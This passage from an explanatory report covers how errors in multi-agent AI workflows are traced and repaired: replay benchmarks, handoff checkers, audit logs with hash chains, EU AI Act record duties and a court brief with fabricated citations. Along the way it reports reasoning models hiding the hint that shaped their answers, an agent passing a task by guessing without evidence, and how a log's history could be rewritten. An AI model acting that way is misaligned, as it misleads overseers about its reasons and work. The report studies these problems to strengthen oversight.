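Here t is the chosen step, a′ is the replacement action and a is the original action. Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails. Canale and Soulis call the second term a placebo because it measures how often the worker recovers just from being restarted at that point. The software deletes explanations and shortens most other text, so the diagnoser cannot pass advice to the worker.

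### An incomplete email

In one job, a customer asked for the compensation he was owed for late deliveries. The worker, a small model called DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, took 44 steps. The check found nothing wrong with the refunds, but reported that the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The worker had sent an email at step 43, so it must have left out something the check required. The 13 diagnosers proposed these repairs:

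| Diagnoser | Step | Replacement action | Success with replacement | Success with original | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, including Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | 43 | Send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
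| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Nine models found the faulty email, but Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund that was already correct. The worker could not take the money back, so every continuation failed. When the original refund was left unchanged, the worker wrote a new email and succeeded three times out of five. A benchmark that compared answers with a label would have marked Gemini's diagnosis wrong, but would not have shown that following it does damage.

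The smaller differences in the table mean little. Three successes in five against none could easily be chance.

### What the 13 models achieved

Canale and Soulis used 62 failures, averaging 66 steps. They kept a failure only if the worker tended to repeat it, succeeding at most once in five tries when restarted before its first irreversible action.

xAI's Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is not reliable. The four Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. With more reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 rose to +47.4.

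Five of the failures were never repaired by any model. One action is often not enough to repair a run that contains several mistakes. In the 13 runs with at least three kinds of error, the models averaged only +13.4 points.

A model's average score is also a poor guide to its diagnosis of a single failure. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna about every failure a second time, it named the same step 74% of the time, and its score on a single failure changed by 21 points on average. Someone with one disputed claim would therefore benefit from getting several diagnoses and testing each.

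Always naming the last step matches the labels on some benchmarks but works less well here. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol choose the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1.

### Why an unchanged rerun is necessary

When the software restarted runs at random steps without fixing anything, the worker succeeded 27.7% of the time. A diagnoser that picked random steps and changed nothing would therefore seem to have repaired more than a quarter of the failures if there were no control. The control brings its score down to −0.6, which is close to zero.

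In Canale and Soulis's results, the control lowered the 13 models' scores by 2 to 12 points, less than the 27.7% chance recovery they say it removes from every score. About 60% of the models' diagnoses named a step in the last quarter of the run, where the worker had less opportunity to recover by itself. The control still changes the models' ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped from fourth by success rate to ninth by score after the subtraction.

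A task that succeeded once can also fail by chance when it is rerun. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, took 54 successful runs by teams of agents and ran each task three more times. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed.

ReplayRCA also describes a rerun that succeeded without fixing the original failure. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because the agents could not extract the weather records. In the rerun, the agents did not get the records either, but they guessed 30% from general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer. Subtracting a control would not reveal a guess like this in a single run, so someone would have to check whether the agents had obtained the evidence.

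### Explaining a failure and preventing it

In the benchmark's second track, a supervisor model monitors a run in progress. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the job is finished, the supervisor can let the worker proceed or replace the pending action. It can intervene only once, without seeing how the run ends. To discourage needless interruptions, the 87 runs include 25 that would succeed without intervention, and each intervention deducts five points.

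Four models did both jobs on the same 62 failures. The scores below leave out the charge for interrupting.

| Model | After the fact | Live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 |

The drop is statistically significant for GPT-6.1 Sol but not for the other three models. Skill at explaining failures therefore may not carry over to preventing them.

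GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs, but it tended to do so too early. In 40% of the runs, it stepped in before the point it later named as the decisive mistake. In 81% of its interventions, it made the worker read a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The worker then still had to make the decision itself and could repeat its mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol may also have done worse because it wrote only about 1,000 tokens per decision, while the two best supervisors wrote about 5,900 and 8,700.

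One of those two was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had also been the worker in 41 of the 62 failures. It had no reasoning step before each action as a worker, but used the maximum amount of reasoning as a supervisor. Its live score of +43.5 on the failing runs is too high to come only from repairing other models' failures, so it must have repaired some of its own. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the worker can evidently be useful if it does more reasoning, even if both tend to miss some of the same errors.

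Most of the runs were heading for failure, which makes the supervisors look better than they would if failures were rare. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash interrupted 3 of the 25 good runs, or 12%. If only 5 runs in 100 were going to fail, a supervisor with that false alarm rate would interrupt about 11 good runs along with the 5 bad ones. False alarms did almost no harm in OpsWorld, but needlessly delaying an insurance payment or an operation might do more.

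### Sharing the blame and looking for the smallest repair

Replacing one action cannot show how two mistakes combine. In the tenancy case, correcting either the planner or the critic would have made the run succeed, so testing one step at a time would make each agent look fully responsible.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint result. The method keeps some of the original steps, lets the model decide the others afresh, and measures how often the run fails. Shah tested it on an artificial case in which the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redone:

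| Original steps kept | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 |
| One | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

Keeping one mistake raises the chance of failure by 0.21 (from 0.09 to 0.30) if the other step is redone, and by 0.70 (from 0.30 to 1.00) if the other mistake stays. The average is 0.455, so each step gets half of the total of 0.91. Shah's estimates from repeated runs were 0.44 and 0.45. An equal split seems fair when the planner and the critic are considered only as causes, but it doesn't account for the critic's explicit duty to check the deadline. Shah tested the method only on artificial cases with known answers, and it needs many reruns.

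In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose three corrections for each step of a failed run. A step counts as responsible if any of its corrections makes the run succeed. The method then keeps the successful correction that changes the fewest words. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

That figure has three weaknesses. Bonagiri and colleagues did not rerun the web-based tasks, but had a language model predict whether the corrected runs would succeed. The model that proposed corrections also saw the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate on one set of search questions fell by 21 percentage points from 21.9%. Finally, the figure does not subtract the success rate of an unchanged rerun.

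Like ReplayRCA, both methods deal with runs by a single agent, so the evidence on teams comes from other studies. Luan and colleagues restarted 536 failed team runs at a suspicious step, with guidance based on what looked wrong there, and repaired 20.15% in one attempt. Restarting at a random step repaired 3.73%, and running the whole task again up to three times repaired 6.90%. The diagnosis helped, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the choice of step from the effect of the guidance.

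*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edited an orchestrator's plan or its instructions to other agents, then continued the run. This turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts at web-based tasks into successes. On the harder tasks, about 60% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction. In one case, the orchestrator told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. Adding the tool and improving the handling of PDF files made three such cases solvable. The designer was at fault in those cases, and editing the agents' messages would not have identified anyone else as the cause.

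### An effective repair need not be the cause

Suppose a worker skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy could fix the run, and so could making it pay the right amount. ReplayRCA gives credit for either repair. Either is enough for a manager who only wants to correct this refund, but a manager who wants to prevent the next wrong one needs to know about step 5.

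The benchmark's conditions are also unusually favourable. OpsWorld is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always gives the same result, and the software can restore any earlier state perfectly. The workers were small models, and nearly all the failures involved late deliveries or recalls. The benchmark included no handoffs between agents, which is where much of the information in the skylight claim went wrong.

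### What a firm would have to store

Ordinary message logs are not enough. Ma and colleagues could not use the published logs of earlier benchmarks and had to collect new runs with the state saved at each step. To rerun part of a job, a firm would need:

- the task, the starting data, and the agents' code, prompts, tools and permissions;
- every request to a model or tool, with the exact reply and the order of events;
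- the model version and the settings that the software actually sent to it;
- copies of the documents and databases as they were at the time;
- hidden details such as the clock, login credentials and the position in the sequence of random numbers.

Even a careful log can record the wrong settings. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), the logs for the Claude models recorded a temperature of zero, which gives the least random output. The software never sent that setting, so the models ran on the provider's default.

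Reruns can also miss hidden details. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday services. With the declared settings, 42 reruns matched the original output, data and test result. Most of the mismatches were harmless, such as a different expiry time for a login, but four runs ended with different data. Also resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised the number of matches to 68. In another case, two reconstructions passed every check, but after a logout one still accepted an old login and the other rejected it.

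A firm should also compare the tool calls in each run, as well as the final decision. Khatchadourian had Claude Sonnet 4 handle 50 data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times for 84% of the problems, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. It quarantined a record with a negative share price in all three runs, but called the tool for alerting a human in only one.

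Recording takes little time or storage. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that added 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per call, although the test agents were very small. The tool removes personal data before saving anything, which protects customers but can interfere with a rerun. If it removed the date from the skylight policy, for example, nobody could reproduce the misreading.

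A firm can keep a copy of an open model, but not of one it rents from another company. The provider may change or withdraw the rented model, so a rerun a year later might test a different agent. When an exact match is impossible, Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest statistically comparing many restored runs with the original behaviour.

### When the work cannot be rerun

Restoring OpsWorld cancels a simulated refund, but a restore cannot undo a real payment, letter or treatment. Luan and colleagues point out that replaying a tool's stored success message does not recreate the tool's effects, so a later step that depends on those effects may fail.

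The decisions can often be rerun even if their effects cannot. An insurer could load the skylight claim into a test system that has no access to the bank or the post, and restore the claim to its state at the intake summary. It would then run the remaining agents five times with the start of cover corrected to 4 March and five times with the misread date of 3 April. If the agents approved the claim with the corrected date and refused it with the misread one, the misreading caused the refusal. The insurer would still have to write to the homeowner and pay.

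Recorded decisions can also be used to test a new safeguard. In one of Chawla and Koul's simulated incidents, a request to sell about $1,000 worth of shares led an agent to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Their tool feeds the recorded order into a new version of the trading software and confirms that a limit now blocks it, without needing a model to repeat the mistake or trading any shares.

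Medical work is harder to rerun. If a diagnostic panel orders a different test after a correction, the patient's file may contain no result for it. The gatekeeper in the MAI-DxO study invented such results, which is acceptable in a benchmark but is not evidence about a real patient. Khatchadourian recommends deciding in advance how to handle requests that have no recorded reply. A hospital could stop the rerun at that point and ask a doctor whether the new test would have been reasonable. The hospital cannot find out how the same patient would have responded to another treatment, so checking the diagnosis is most useful before treatment begins.

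## Maat: automatic checks at each handoff, and records that can be trusted

Rerunning a failed job can explain an error, but by then the letter may have gone out or the treatment may have begun. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a program that checks each handoff before the next agent receives it. The program compares the handoff with an "anchor", a file of facts and rules that the workflow must respect, such as required fields, payment limits and approved suppliers. It contains no language model, and the same handoff, anchor and settings always produce the same verdict.

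In one demonstration, a pricing agent gave a customer a 40% discount, although the contract allowed only 10%. The arithmetic was right, so without Maat the next agent issued the invoice. With Maat, the handoff failed and no invoice went out.

### The seven checks

Elina numbers Maat's checks from 1 to 7 but keeps secret the order in which the software runs them, because that order is part of a commercial product.

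| Check | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1. Plan | Confirm that the planned workflow is well formed |
| 2. Handoff | Confirm that the output contains every required field |
| 3. Depth | Set how strictly Maat examines a handoff |
| 4. Role | Confirm that an agent stayed within its declared role |
| 5. Health | Watch for signs that a run is in trouble |
| 6. Circuit breaker | Stop an agent that keeps failing |
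| 7. Consistency | Confirm that names, identifiers and figures stay the same across handoffs |

Business-specific rules, such as the discount limit, supplement these checks. The main tests mostly exercised checks 2 and 7 and the business rules. In a separate test, the circuit breaker never stopped a healthy pipeline and always stopped one that Elina had built to fail repeatedly. Health monitoring needs thresholds tuned to each workflow. There is little evidence about the role check.

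### A referral passes through three agents

Suppose a family doctor's notes describe a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and has had black stools for two days. An intake agent summarises the notes, a medication agent reviews the drugs and decides how urgent the case is, and a letter agent writes the referral to a hospital clinic. The anchor requires every handoff to the letter agent to include a patient number, drug, dose and urgency.

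| Mistake by the medication agent | Result |
|---|---|
| It changes the patient number from 4471 to 4417 | Check 7 should stop the run |
| It leaves out the dose | Check 2 should stop the run |
| It marks the case as routine | The handoff passes |

Black stools in a patient on warfarin can be a sign of internal bleeding, which needs urgent attention. But the patient number, drug and dose all match the earlier summary, and "routine" is a permitted value. The hospital could add a rule that makes this combination urgent, but a doctor would have to think of it in advance, along with every other dangerous combination.

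An error in the first summary is also hard to catch. If the intake agent copies the patient number wrongly, the later agents repeat it and check 7 finds no change. The skylight claim had the same problem, because all four agents used the same wrong date, 3 April. Maat could have caught the error only if the anchor had held the correct date, taken directly from the insurer's database.

### False alarms in the tests

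Elina tested Maat on six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents, in 522 trials. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. In many trials, Elina planted an error in data that the agents treated as reliable, then compared runs without Maat with runs in which Maat could stop the work. An ordinary program scored each run on seven points.

The first version of the paper reported gains in all six workflows. Elina later discovered that some of the scoring programs gave full marks to any early halt, even when Maat had stopped correct work. A manual review of all 94 halts found that 45 stopped a planted error, 13 stopped an error that nobody had planted, one was a justified request for help, and 35 (37%) were false alarms.

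The corrected results report the change in score in two ways. The first leaves out runs that Maat halted without a verified error, and the second counts them as failed work.

| Workflow | Halts | False alarms | Change without unexplained halts | Change counting them as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
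| Process discovery | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| Online retail | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

The first change makes Maat look better than it is, because it ignores most of the harm from false alarms and counts a justified halt as a full success even though it produces no finished work. The second makes Maat look worse than it is if a person can quickly review and release a halted handoff. But in the hospital workflow, that person would have found nothing wrong in 17 of 22 cases, and might soon start approving halted handoffs without reading them.

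None of the false alarms came from the language model. In 22 cases, the circuit breaker carried over its state from earlier trials, which switched Maat to its strictest setting. At that setting, Maat required a source for each handoff but missed sources that the agents had attached to individual fields. In another eight cases, Maat treated a valid empty answer, such as no declared allergies, as missing information. Elina has since fixed these faults and checked the fixes against saved outputs, but has not yet tested them in new runs.

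Maat also missed errors. In the hospital tests, the check meant to catch a changed patient number failed, although other checks caught a dropped allergy and an inconsistent dose. In the insurance tests, a consistency check caught a changed policyholder number. A hospital would therefore need to test each rule on realistic data before relying on it, starting in Maat's warning mode, which records problems without stopping the work.

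Other designs try to catch errors that no rule covers, or to recover from errors. In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on logs to flag runs with an unusual duration, token count or wording. The network doesn't need a rule for each error, but a mistaken "routine" may look normal to it if calmly worded. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) adds recovery mechanisms to fixed rules. If an agent drifts from its rules at rate α and recovers at a faster rate γ, the expected drift stays within α/γ. For example, a drift rate of 0.1 and a recovery rate of 0.5 limit the expected drift to 0.2.

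### Proving that agents will not wait forever

A handoff can also fail because it never happens. Suppose the medication agent waits for the intake agent to confirm a dose, while the intake agent waits for the medication agent's decision. Neither can continue, which programmers call a deadlock. Tests can miss a deadlock that occurs only when messages arrive in a particular order.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) shows how to rule out deadlocks in advance. A message sequence chart has a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. The developer writes one description of the whole workflow, and software called ZipperGen uses it to derive a separate program for each agent.

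In the main example, a planner sends its plan to an executor and sometimes also to a reviewer, and an orchestrator combines the results. The executor might finish before the reviewer starts. An orchestrator that took whichever message came first could then get stuck. ZipperGen has the planner tell the orchestrator whether a review is coming, so the orchestrator knows which message to wait for.

Bollig and colleagues prove that any partly finished run of the derived programs can finish, and they checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof assumes that every loop eventually stops, and it does not cover a model call that never returns. It also does not examine how each agent does its work. In another of their examples, two models assess whether a patient has sepsis, exchange their reasons and reconsider until they agree or reach a limit. The proof covers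 the exchange of messages, but both models could still agree on the wrong diagnosis.

A small experiment shows the same gap. Bollig and colleagues asked language models to write workflows for an arithmetic problem in which any division by zero should make the whole result 0. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow in all ten attempts, but only six gave the right answer. The other four set only the division to 0 and returned −10.

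The method can still protect a patient. A developer can specify that the referral goes out only after a doctor approves it, and the derived programs will keep that order, though they cannot ensure that the doctor reads the letter.

### Springdrift: a system built for auditing

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system of the same name, built for agents that run for weeks. The system focuses on reconstructing decisions afterwards. It logs every model call, tool call, safety decision and assignment to a helper agent, and links each to the request that started it. In normal operation, it adds log entries but does not change or delete them. It also saves regular copies in Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of files.

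Brady ran Springdrift for 23 days with one operator, which produced 24,035 log entries and 41.3 megabytes of data. For one decision on 28 March, the log records a 56-second sequence of six model calls and five tool calls, which an investigator can follow without access to the running system. This shows that such logging is practical, but Brady did not compare Springdrift with other systems or test whether outsiders could find errors more easily.

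The trial also exposed a flaw in how the system identified senders. One tool let helper agents put messages into the main agent's input as if the human operator had typed them. The main agent identified the problem after some odd conversations, and Brady confirmed it and replaced the tool. Until then, even a complete and unaltered log could have attributed a helper's message to the operator.

### What a record needs

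To avoid such confusion, a record has to identify who acted and on whose authority. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for every action. For the referral letter, they might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | The letter agent proposes to send the referral |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic checks, their version and their verdicts |
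| Human approval | The doctor's identity, the time and the text the doctor saw |
| Execution | The exact command that ran |
| Effects | The clinic's confirmation or an error message |
| Context provenance | The notes and earlier outputs that the agent used |
| Code provenance | The versions of the agent and its tools |
| Delegation provenance | The agent that requested the letter, and the limits of its authority |

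The record also needs the exact model version and settings. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The complaint arrives months later, when the bank may already have changed the model or its instructions. The bank must find out which version gave the advice and who approved it, but that information is often scattered across configuration files and emails.

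Recording an agent's inputs matters as much as recording its outputs. In the TraceElephant tests, a fuller record made it easier to find the faulty step. A long-running agent may condense its history to save space, which can remove a dose or an instruction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording which identifiers and constraints the agent kept or dropped each time it does this, with a pointer to the full text.

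Parallel work makes the order of events harder to interpret. If one agent checks allergies while another checks doses, the recorder has to write one entry before the other, although neither agent has seen the other's result. Bindschaedler and colleagues number the entries and can label those that ran in parallel, so an investigator doesn't mistake the order of the entries for cause and effect.

### A chain of three entries

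Anyone who can edit a log can also rewrite the history of a mistake. A hash chain makes this easier to detect. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n + fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Real fingerprints are much longer than the invented ones here, and the word "GENESIS" marks the start of the chain.

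| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake agent: patient 4471, warfarin 5 mg | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Medication agent: routine | 7c1e | b902 |
| 3 | Letter agent: referral sent | b902 | 41da |

If somebody later changes 5 mg to 3 mg, the fingerprint of entry 1 no longer matches the 7c1e stored in entry 2. But a person with full control of the log could recalculate all three fingerprints, or delete entry 3 and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. To detect this, someone else must hold a copy of the last fingerprint.

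Even an intact chain does not prove that the intake agent recorded the right dose, that "routine" was a sound judgement, or that the system recorded every event. An intruder who takes over the computer can also write new entries that are false from the start.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish combined fingerprints on a public blockchain for use in disputes between organisations, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. In their tests, mostly on artificial workloads, the system detected every alteration, deletion and reordering. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. A hospital that only needs an internal record can instead use storage that prevents overwriting.

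Signatures offer further protection. *AUDITA* (2026) traces the idea to PeerReview, an older system in which each computer signs its messages and witnesses check the logs. The signatures tie a detected fault to the computer responsible and make it possible to refute false accusations against the others. If the clinic and the family doctor used separate agents, signed messages could show which side had changed the patient number.

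### Common formats for tracing

Organisations can combine their records more easily if they describe events in the same way. PROV, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted in 2013, uses entities, activities and agents to describe where something came from. The referral letter is an entity, writing it is an activity, and PROV's "agents" include people and organisations as well as software. A PROV record could link the letter to the summary and the summary to the doctor's notes.

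*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such provenance models leave out what work remains and who has to do it. Its method accepts a change in a task's status only if the record links the change to a responsible agent and valid evidence. Under this rule, the medication agent could not mark a drug interaction check as complete just by writing that it had done one. It would need evidence such as a result from the drug database.

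OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project for monitoring software, is developing more specific conventions for AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's name, identifier and version. It also has separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that answered, which can reveal an unexpected substitution.

The OpenTelemetry project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). A firm that adopts them should record which version it used, because field names may change.

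### Whether written reasons are the real ones

Bindschaedler and colleagues store the action a model proposes but not its written reasoning. The reasoning's format varies between models, it can contain private information, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. Investigators lose possible clues, but the reasoning may be misleading anyway.

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, reasoning models often used a hint in a question to choose their answer but didn't mention the hint in their written reasoning. Cemri and colleagues found a different problem in agent teams, a mismatch between reasoning and action. A model can leave out the hint that influenced its answer and still act consistently with its written reasoning.

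An agent's explanation can also be right. In Brady's trial, the agent noticed that its activity totals did not match its individual records and described a fault in the logging software. The log entries confirmed this, which makes the episode more persuasive than an explanation alone. Brady chose this and four other episodes as illustrations and did not measure how often the agent's explanations were accurate.

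The same approach works for the referral. If the medication agent writes that it chose "routine" because the patient was stable, a tester could rerun that step with an unstable patient and see whether the urgency changes. If the urgency stays the same over several runs, the stated reason probably had little influence on the choice.

### Full records and confidentiality

The information most useful for tracing the referral, such as the doctor's notes, is also the most private. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that software not record a model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. A log with only the default fields could show which model handled the referral and how many tokens it used. It would not include the patient number, the dose or the decision that the case was routine, so an investigator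 could not use it to trace any of the three mistakes.

For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the log. Engineers can then monitor delays and crashes without access to medical notes, and an authorised investigator can still open them.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each event with its own key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can use the fingerprints to confirm that the decrypted texts are the originals. This works only if the hospital cooperates in choosing the keys. A court could instead order the hospital to hand over the key for a whole batch of events, which would decrypt them all.

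Fingerprints alone do not always protect privacy. If a log contained the hash of just a four-digit patient number, anyone could calculate the hashes of all 10,000 possible numbers and find the match. Hashing the number together with a long secret value prevents this.

Separate storage also lets the hospital delete the notes when any legal retention period ends, without breaking the chain. The remaining fingerprints would still reveal tampering with the log, but nobody could use them to recover the dose or learn why the medication agent treated the case as routine.

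## The EU AI Act and a sanctioned court brief: who must keep records and who answers

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It requires companies to keep logs and make human oversight possible for systems it classes as high-risk. The 2025 American case *Lacey v. State Farm* shows what can go wrong when work passes between two organisations and nobody mentions where it came from.

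### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act because its use is listed in Annex III or because it falls under a product safety law listed in Annex I. The Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A diagnostic panel sold as a medical device would probably be high-risk under one of the Annex I laws. A system handling the skylight claim would probably not be high-risk, because the insurance entry in Annex III concerns pricing and risk assessment for life and health cover.

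The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. In the definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional work.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
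| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The official text of *Article 12*, published by the European Commission, calls for a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

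The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that, for other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A provider might therefore log only what each agent wrote and argue that this is enough, although in the TraceElephant tests a fuller record made the faulty step easier to find. Article 12 also does not itself prohibit altering the logs.

Article 14, as quoted in SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide*, requires that human overseers can interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under *Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk,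 it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people must also tell those people that it is doing so.

Six months is the minimum period for keeping logs, and it may be too short for investigating an error. In the hypothetical mortgage case that Ojewale and colleagues describe, the complaint arrives months after the advice. The rule for providers, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, also requires the period to suit the system's purpose. Deployers have the same duty, and banks must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

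### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, none of these four articles applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The regulation did not change the four articles.

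Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The regulation does not define a significant change, so it is unclear whether replacing the model behind one agent, as developers often do, would end the exemption for the whole workflow. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### A loan application and its suppliers

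Suppose a bank uses three agents, each from a different company, to assess personal loan applications. A reading agent extracts the applicant's income from payslips, a scoring agent assesses the risk, and a drafting agent writes the decision letter. All three use a language model from a fourth company.

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition does not depend on the number of agents or suppliers, so it fits both the scoring agent alone and the whole workflow. The 2026 regulation mentions agentic AI in a list of codes for the bodies that assess systems, but that mention does not establish whether the agent or the workflow counts as the system.

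Treating the workflow as one system makes more sense than treating each agent as its own. Article 12 ties traceability to the system's intended purpose, which here is deciding on a loan, and that takes all three agents. If each agent were a separate system, the reading agent might not be high-risk, and its maker might have no duty to log the income figure it passed on. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on how these articles apply, which could settle whether the agents count as one system.

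If the workflow is one system, the provider depends on who assembled it and for what purpose:

- If a software company sells the assembled workflow under its own name, that company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.
- If the bank combines the agents itself and puts the result into service under its own name, it is both provider and deployer.
- If the bank buys a general document tool and turns it into a credit assessment system, the bank becomes the provider of that system.

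The last rule comes from Article 25. As activeMind.legal's *Article 25* sets out, a company also becomes the provider if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

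In the first case, where a software company sells the workflow, the duties to keep records would fall as follows:

| Party | Role | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Provider | Builds logging into the workflow and keeps the logs it controls |
| Bank | Deployer | Keeps the logs it controls |
| Makers of the agents and the model | Suppliers | No duty to keep logs under these articles, but must agree in writing what information and access they will give the provider |

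The 2026 amendments allow fines for companies that neglect the written agreement or the duty to help a new provider. Suppliers of free, open-source tools do not need such an agreement, but suppliers of general-purpose models do.

Because of the phrase "under their control", neither the software company nor the bank has to keep the exact requests that the agents sent to the model if only the model's developer stores them. If the reading agent mistook an applicant's monthly income for annual income, the bank would have the refusal letter and the software company might have the score, but the request that produced the wrong figure could be gone. The software company can prevent this by recording every request itself or by making the written agreement cover those records.

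These rules also don't determine who compensates an applicant for a wrongful refusal. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, note that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. The applicant would have to rely on other laws, and the companies would have to rely on their contracts with one another.

### Lacey v. State Farm

Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, jointly represented Lacey in her lawsuit against her insurer. The case involved people using AI tools, not a multi-agent system, but the error spread through a handoff much like those between agents. The account below comes from the order (C.D. Cal., 2025) of the special master Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court appointed to handle part of the case.

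The parties disagreed about which documents State Farm could keep confidential, and Wilner asked for short additional briefs. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to produce an outline and sent it to K&L Gates without mentioning the tools. Lawyers there put the material into the brief without asking how their colleague had produced it. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

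About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way. At least two of the authorities did not exist, and several quotations from court decisions were false. The brief attributed one of these quotations, a long passage supporting Lacey's position, to a real 1985 decision that does not contain it.

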